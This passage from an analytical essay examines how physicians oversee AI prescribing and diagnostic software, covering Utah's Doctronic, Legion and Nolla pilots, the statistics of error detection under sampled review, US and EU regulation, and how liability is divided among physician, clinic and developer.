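In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated or poorly suited medicine for months or years. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answer was reasonable for the first phase but doesn't apply to the later ones.

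In a June letter about those later phases, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and warned of automation bias. Before the state reduces review, the college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including evidence on the clinically significant problems that the software misses. The studies of planted errors support its concern, because a pilot like Utah's would have counted a physician's acceptance of a wrong suggestion as agreement.

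The state has since formed a working group with the licensing board and started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, and the slides for the board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Access to the record could strengthen the review considerably, because the record may contain facts the patient never mentioned to the software.

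#### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed software from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the service has three stages of physician review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the process. Patients scan their face and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. The software then issues prescriptions itself to another 400 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

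Some of the state's published conditions are stricter. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, a pilot must show at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that force the software to block a patient or hand the case to a person. For Nolla, these rules cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

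Acne creams are a sensible place to start because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The American Medical Association's John Whyte still doubted that AI practising on its own could meet the standards that apply to people.

| Pilot | Physician approves before release | Physician checks every case afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per medicine group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
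| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time as Nolla's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will refill medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans that physical therapists will review at first. Both companies need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight.

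### What a clean record proves

These stages assume that a run of cases without a serious error justifies lighter review. A longer run is stronger evidence. If a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, the highest error rate still plausible after n cases without a serious error.

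The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If the reviewer notices only a share d of serious errors, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d). The last column below sets d to one in three, roughly the share of flawed drafts that physicians corrected in Biro's simulation.

| Cases with no serious error found | Limit if the reviewer notices every error | Limit if the reviewer notices one in three |
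|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Nolla's first 100 patients could all be treated without a serious error even if the software makes one for every 40 patients on average. The same limit applies to the Boston study, where supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors found if the reviewer catches every error, and about 9,000 if the reviewer catches a third of them. Having two physicians review each prescription should help, but less so if they tend to miss the same errors.

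Whether an error limit is low enough depends on the harm an error could cause. At a rate of 0.6%, a service that wrote 10,000 prescriptions would make 60 serious errors. That may be tolerable if the worst likely result is a badly irritated face. The same rate would be much harder to accept for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, because a wrong renewal could contribute to a dangerous bleed.

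Agreement rates are a weaker test than a clean record. A 95% threshold over 100 cases allows five disagreements, however serious. Software can also pass a short run by luck. If it agreed with physicians 91% of the time in the long run, the rate for Doctronic's recommended renewals, it would still reach 95% in about one in ten runs of 100 cases.

A company can also provide evidence from before the launch. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in the company's internal tests. That many cases could reveal far more than 100 patients can, if they resemble the app's users and someone outside the company checks the answers.

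### What a monthly sample can find

When physicians review only a sample, most errors reach patients unreviewed. The sample is meant to reveal recurring faults so that the service can correct them. If 1% of prescriptions contain a particular error, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

Suppose a service writes 500 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 10% of them at the end of each month. If an error occurs in 1% of prescriptions, the physician would take two and a half months on average to see the first example, and by then about 13 patients would have been affected. If the physician recognised the error only a third of the time, catching it would take more than six months on average, and about 32 patients would have been affected.

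A rule that sets only a percentage therefore protects patients of small services least. Reviewing 10% of 5,000 prescriptions a month is a strong check, but reviewing 10% of 100 would catch an error that occurs in 1% of prescriptions in only about one month in ten. A minimum number of cases would work better while a service is small, even if that meant checking nearly all of them.

### Choosing the cases a physician sees

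A physician who checks a random sample spends most of that time on cases where the model's output is sound. In selective review, the system sends physicians the cases most likely to need review, based on risk, uncertainty or disagreement.

Fixed rules can pick out risky patients without relying on the model to recognise its own mistake. Legion's software, for example, must hand over anyone who shows signs of suicidality or mania, is pregnant, or asks for a human. But a rule works only if the software has the relevant information, which a patient may not know or may not want to share.

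The model's uncertainty is another signal, but its value varies. In the lung-slide trial, every wrong prediction was among the cases where the model was least confident. ASHABot referred only the questions it couldn't answer, so all nine of its wrong answers in the pilot would have bypassed the nurse-midwives. Disagreement between models, as in Qazi's traffic light, can catch some confident mistakes if the other models don't make the same ones.

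Selective review can leave fewer errors than reviewing every draft or none. In the earlier example, the model produced 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, and a reviewer who corrected half of them and spoiled one sound draft in 20 left 59 errors. If a warning system flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the sound ones, the same reviewer sees only 114 drafts, corrects eight and spoils about five, which leaves about 17 errors. Review helps here because 14% of the flagged drafts are wrong, which is above this reviewer's break-even point of 9.1%.

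The gain is small, and four wrong drafts would still reach patients unflagged. Selective review also needs a physician to check a random sample of unflagged drafts, because otherwise the service would not learn about these errors.

#### Algorithms that learn when to defer

Researchers have tried to learn from data which cases are best left to the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) described CoDoC, a system that works alongside AI that reads medical images. CoDoC learns from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. From these it estimates the range of scores in which the AI is more reliable than the clinician. It accepts the AI's answer in that range and defers to the clinician for the rest. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% with no increase in missed cancers, compared with the usual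 reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, then tested a simpler scheme on women attending screening. An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see the AI's findings. In the first results, from about 80,000 women, the scheme reduced the reading workload by 44% and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is stronger evidence for lighter review of low-risk cases than for leaving them unread.

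These methods are harder to apply to a chatbot. An AI that reads mammograms gives one score for one question, while a chatbot's draft may name the right disease but leave out an urgent test. A developer would need separate scores for the diagnosis, the plan and the advice on urgency. It would also need past conversations that a physician had judged independently and experts had checked, much like the data for the paired-error audit.

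### Software as the supervisor

An automated supervisor can check every case. Doctronic's agreement calls for a language model that judges all patient interactions, along with alerts for dangerous drug interactions and other urgent risks. In the service with 500 prescriptions a month, an error that occurs in 1% of prescriptions would appear in five of them. If an automated checker had a 30% chance of catching each one, it would flag at least one in about 83% of months. A physician who reviewed a sample of 50 prescriptions and never missed an error would find at least one in only about 40% of months.

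This comparison assumes that the checker has a separate chance of catching the error in each case. If it can't recognise that kind of error at all, it will miss all five every month. Someone also has to read its warnings, and may overlook the useful ones if the checker flags hundreds of sound prescriptions. The results from Doctronic's first five months cover the physicians' reviews, so they don't show how well its automated judge performs.

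The Advocate programme, funded by the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease and a separate supervisory agent to monitor them in use. A clinic could test such a supervisor the same way it tests physicians, by planting known errors and counting how many it flags. Until the supervisor passes that test on the kinds of errors that matter most, it is safer as an addition to physician sampling than as a replacement.

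### When review should tighten again

Under Utah's rules, a company running a pilot must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The software then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians review every case again. A pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance to the next stage.

A single serious error weakens a service's safety record but does not prove that the service is unsafe. With one error in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 500 cases, the limit would be 0.95% instead of 0.6%, and the service would need about 290 more cases without another error to get back to 0.6%. The count matters less if an investigation finds a cause that could affect other patients, such as a drug interaction missing from the software's rules. The company should then fix the cause and test the repair before it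 resumes.

Review should also tighten after a model update, because a clean record applies only to the version that was reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its referrals overcautious. The tuned software would approve renewals for patients whom the earlier version sent to a physician, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those patients. A developer can easily run a new version on stored cases to see which decisions change, but can't learn from them which questions the new version would have asked. After a substantial update, physicians should therefore check every case again for a time, and do so before release if an error could do lasting harm.

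The same applies when the scope widens. Nolla's adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Neither teenagers nor patients seeking birth control would resemble the adults with acne in the current pilot, so each group would need its own record.

Performance can also drift while the software stays the same, because patients, drugs and guidelines change. Utah's companies have to report agreement rates, referrals, hard stops and complaints, any of which could reveal drift. A fall in referrals deserves as much attention as a rise, since the software may be missing patients who need to be referred. In a sample of 50, though, a drop in agreement from 96% to 90% is only three cases and could easily be chance. A sensible response is to check a larger sample straight away rather than wait for next month's figures.

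The company has a financial reason to explain away a bad month, because each return to full review takes more of its physicians' time. So someone else should be able to order that return. In Utah, the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will also help oversee the expanded programme, which now includes two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health.

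## Who is responsible for a decision the physician approved?

Utah's pilots needed a waiver because US states let only licensed people practise medicine. Outside those pilots, a physician has to adopt the software's diagnosis or prescription as their own decision. The physician then answers for it to a licensing board and, if the patient is harmed, possibly to a court. Most rules on medical AI build on this arrangement. They specify who must review the output and what the reviewer must be able to do, but hardly any require evidence that the review catches errors.

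### What state laws ask of the reviewer

In September 2026, California wrote the licensing principle into Assembly Bill 1979, an AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary, the law bars clinics and hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. They must also take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. State medical boards can act against physicians who break the law.

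The law protects a physician's ability to judge, but the physician might not use it. If a physician approves a queue of drafts without opening a transcript, someone will have to decide whether the chatbot has performed the licensed function "independently". The chatbot did all the work, but the physician's name on each draft suggests that it did not act independently.

An older California law, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the disclaimer must stay on display throughout. The clinic is exempt from these requirements if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclaimer requirement as existing law in August 2026.

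The exemption makes sense when the physician has adopted the message as their own, because a warning that AI wrote it could then mislead the patient about who is responsible for it. But the bill does not define "reviewed", so a physician who skims the draft gets the same exemption as one who checks it against the transcript. The reviewer need not be a physician. The flawed drafts that physicians sent unedited in Biro's simulation would probably count as reviewed under the bill.

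In a service like Google's, the patient would see the disclaimer during the interview, when nobody checks the AI's messages before they are sent, but not on the approved diagnosis and plan. The clinic could also omit the instructions for reaching a human from the approved version, even though the patient would then have a plan to ask about.

California requires more of employers. Under another law signed the same day as Assembly Bill 1979, a manager who fires or disciplines a worker on an AI system's advice must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. For a physician, the equivalent would be to call the patient, perform an examination or check the health record, because reading only the AI's draft before approving it adds no evidence.

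Other states have concentrated on psychotherapy. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide it, while Nevada prohibits companies from making AI mental health chatbots available. Utah allows them if they disclose that they are AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the subject in September 2026, calling it too broad. Opponents had argued that it would make clinicians sign off on even routine AI activity. This worry is reasonable because a duty to approve everything leaves less time for the cases that need attention.

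### The FDA's condition of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a clinician's role can determine whether software counts as one. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016. The agency's current reading of that exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version three weeks old. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

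1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, on what data, and for which patients. The output should also show the clinician what is known about the patient and what is unknown or missing, which would help with the ambiguous "N/A" entries in g-AMIE's notes. The FDA advises against overloading the clinician and suggests putting the most important information first.

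The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. For example, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can escape enforcement, but software that does so for back pain after an injury cannot. This is awkward for a diagnostic chatbot because it cannot determine whether a complaint is urgent until it has asked about it. For example, the woman who vomited what looked like coffee grounds began by describing a burning pain in her stomach.

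#### The same diagnosis for two readers

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles review before release. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, if the clinician is meant to review, revise and finalise it. This applies even if the software names only one condition because the alternatives are highly improbable.

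Software that makes recommendations to patients, by contrast, meets the definition of a device. By that reading, a list of possible conditions might be exempt when a physician reads it first, but not when the chatbot gives it to the patient, as AMIE did in Boston. Developers therefore have a regulatory reason to put a physician between the model and the patient, even if the physician catches no errors. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a message to the patient that the model writes and a physician releases.

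The FDA doesn't enforce its rules against every patient-facing device, and it refers developers to older policies that set out which ones it will pursue. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticises the January guidance for including so little about consumer tools. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health that month and said it was not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from a health law centre at Harvard, argues that such a statement is not enough to escape regulation.

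#### No test of the reviewer

The guidance defines automation bias and uses it to explain why independent review is a condition. It cites only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems for the idea, although direct evidence from physicians now exists. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Asked what usability testing would demonstrate this, he said the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for such evidence if it had doubts.

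A developer can probably satisfy the FDA by giving physicians the means to check a draft. The physicians in the studies of planted errors also had the means to check, and most missed the errors. Under a stronger condition, developers would have to plant errors in the output and report how many of them clinicians found.

The FDA may be moving in that direction, though slowly. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, open for comment until 19 October. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years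 away.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives the most detailed account of it in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A function that acts under a clinician's supervision would rank as less risky than one that acts with full autonomy. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive. Functions aimed at patients may rank as riskier because patients cannot check the output.

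Physicians often fail to check the model's output, so the credit for supervision should depend on how well the supervision works. Of the ten test elements that Innolitics lists, only the one on communication mentions automation bias. The FDA does suggest having independent clinicians review samples of a device's real outputs after launch, which could show how many errors the supervising physicians missed.

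### What Europe will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer in more detail than the US rules do. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

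These duties overlap with the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues proposed, but Article 14 does not mention time. A clinic could appoint a competent, well-trained physician and still allow only one minute per draft, although a court might decide that "support" includes enough time. Awareness alone is also a weak safeguard, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

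None of this binds medical systems yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, effective 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. High-risk systems covered by product safety legislation, which includes the EU's rules on medical devices, must now comply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to the European Parliament. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027.

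Article 14 may not fully apply to medical chatbots even in 2028. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism for limiting the act's requirements where sector rules, such as those for medical devices, already contain equivalent ones. The effect will depend on what the EU accepts as equivalent to Article 14's requirement that systems be designed for human oversight.

### What the profession asks

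The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) contains the strictest version of physician oversight. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect clinical care. Read literally, this rules out review after the fact. It may even rule out review before release and require live supervision, because the chatbot's questions shape the patient's history before any physician sees it.

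The association also holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but it wants legal liability to be "shared and proportional" among developers, health care organisations and physicians, according to their roles in design, deployment and use. These positions are compatible if responsibility means a duty to the patient and liability means an obligation to pay damages. Courts do not always separate the two, and a developer's lawyer could quote the statement on responsibility against the physician.

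In the United States, 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards also holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. Physicians should be able to give a reason for following the AI's advice as well as for departing from it, and a good outcome does not excuse following it without a reason. This is a better standard than a signature because it depends on the physician's reasoning. But it is hard to enforce when the AI's draft includes reasons, as g-AMIE's notes do, because a physician can repeat them without checking them.

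The American Medical Association adopted its own policies in June 2026, calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Audits could help patients more than the other two measures if they cover the reviewers as well as the software.

### Whom the patient can sue

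Suppose the woman with the kidney infection sues. The model proposed antibiotic tablets, a physician approved them, and she became seriously ill overnight because she could not keep them down. She could try to hold three parties responsible, and each would have a reply.

| Defendant | Her argument | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing physician | The transcript mentioned the vomiting, and a competent physician would have read it | Most physicians would have missed it, or the clinic allowed too little time |
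| Clinic | It employs the physician, chose the software and set the pace of review | The physician was free to read the transcript and change the plan |
| Developer | The software wrote a dangerous plan from a history that ruled it out | The physician had the information and the final say |

Courts are most familiar with the claim against the physician. In a negligence case, they generally compare the physician's conduct with what a reasonably careful physician would have done, and research on missed errors could help either side. A physician could cite Biro's study, in which most physicians missed each planted error, to argue that the miss was ordinary. If that argument succeeded, the patient would need to recover from someone else. The physician's defence would be stronger still if the patient had never mentioned the vomiting and the model had never asked about it.

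The developer's reply relies on the doctrine of superseding cause, under which a later event can break the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm. Here, that event would be the physician's failure to correct the draft. Developers could then cite a review meant to protect the patient as a defence, even for errors they knew reviewers usually miss.

#### The bill that would have removed the defence

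California law already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In 2026 the legislature passed another bill, AB 2575, that would also have stopped defendants from treating a health worker's failure to override the AI as a superseding cause. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), the bill's author was concerned that workers face blame for following algorithmic recommendations that fail.

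The April version covered defendants who had "developed, modified, or used" the tool, which could include the physician. A later version, reproduced by CalMatters, covered those who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" it. That wording applies more clearly to the companies and institutions that choose the software and decide how staff use it.

National Nurses United (2026), whose California affiliate co-sponsored AB 2575, said the bill would stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who used the tool. The state's medical and hospital associations opposed it. In a letter to senators (California Hospital Association, *Vote NO on AB 2575*, 2026), the opposing coalition argued that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. If that is right, it is fair to hold the clinician responsible. But the argument poorly describes a service in which the model writes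 the diagnosis, the plan and the message, and the physician changes nothing.

The bill had other contested parts, including a requirement to tell staff about new AI tools 90 days in advance, so its opponents did not necessarily object to the liability clause. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised its aims and urged the legislature to revisit the subject.

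European patients may find it easier to sue developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who sues under it needs to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

### The physician as a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues warned in a 2024 article that clinicians risk becoming what they called "liability sinks" for AI. A clinician who signs off on AI advice may absorb the legal consequences of other people's decisions, such as the developer's choice of training data or the clinic's choice of queue length, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from the parts around it.

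The argument is strongest for errors that the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching, such as a question the model never asked. It is weaker when the missing fact was on the screen, as in the first version of the kidney infection case, because it is reasonable to expect a physician to read the transcript. A fair rule would separate these cases, which requires a record of what the physician could see and how long they had to review it.

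#### What mock jurors think

An experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) suggests how juries might react. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice did not face less blame than those who accepted it.

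Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share was about 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and 50% if the AI had missed it too. People therefore judged the radiologist more harshly for contradicting a correct AI, but agreeing with an incorrect one gave the radiologist little or no protection.

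The participants individually read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. A physician editing a chatbot's draft is also in a different position from a radiologist reading a scan. The results are a better guide to what physicians may fear than to what courts will decide.

#### How fear of a lawsuit could distort review

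A physician who worries about these judgements has a reason to leave the draft's diagnoses alone. If the physician deletes a diagnosis that turns out to be correct, there is a written record that the software suggested it and the physician removed it. Approving a wrong diagnosis that looks standard is easier to defend. A physician under time pressure may therefore find approval both the quickest and the safest choice, and approve drafts without properly reviewing them.

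The same fear can also lead physicians to make needless edits. An edit shows that the physician did something, while a careful reading that ends in no change leaves almost no trace. Patients rarely sue over an extra test or warning, so physicians can protect themselves by adding them. Some additions will help, as the hospital warning did for the woman with possible bleeding, but others will bring costs, false alarms and anxiety.

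In the break-even formula, reluctance to overrule the model lowers both s (wrong drafts corrected) and f (right drafts spoiled). Defensive additions raise f without necessarily raising s. Neither habit encourages physicians to read the transcript and call the patient, which would be more useful.

This reasoning is plausible, but no study has measured how liability changes physicians' review of a chatbot's drafts. The reviewers in Google's trial faced no lawsuits, yet their edits lowered the diagnostic ratings of g-AMIE's drafts more often than they raised them. Harmful edits can therefore occur without liability, though liability could make them more common.

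### The case for one accountable physician

Supporters of physician responsibility reasonably reply that a harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened, correct the treatment and answer to a court or licensing board, and a physician can do all three. If responsibility is spread among a model developer, a software company, a clinic and an insurer, each can blame the others, and a sick patient may not have the money or time to find out who was at fault. Physicians also carry malpractice insurance, so a successful claim is likely to be paid.

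Holding physicians personally responsible can also improve care before anything goes wrong. A physician who is responsible for the drafts has a reason to refuse an unsafe tool or an impossible workload, and a clinic may listen because it needs the physician's signature. But this works only if the physician can refuse without losing their job. AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding the technology or for following it, and such a protection would make the case for holding physicians responsible much stronger.

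The reply is convincing about whom the patient should be able to reach, but not about who should pay for errors. A clinic can name a physician for each approved decision and still agree by contract that it, or the developer, will cover claims for errors the physician could not reasonably have caught. The patient still has a named person to contact, and the companies that control the software and the workload keep a financial reason to improve them.

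Such an agreement would depend on good records, including what the review screen showed, whether the physician opened the transcript and what they changed. They could protect a physician whose clinic allowed one minute per draft, but an employer could also use them to set quotas or shift blame. The World Medical Association would allow data that identifies clinicians to be used for quality improvement only with their knowledge and agreement, and never to penalise them. A clinic that plants errors to test its reviewers should accept similar limits, since physicians who expect punishment for a miss have reason to resist the test.
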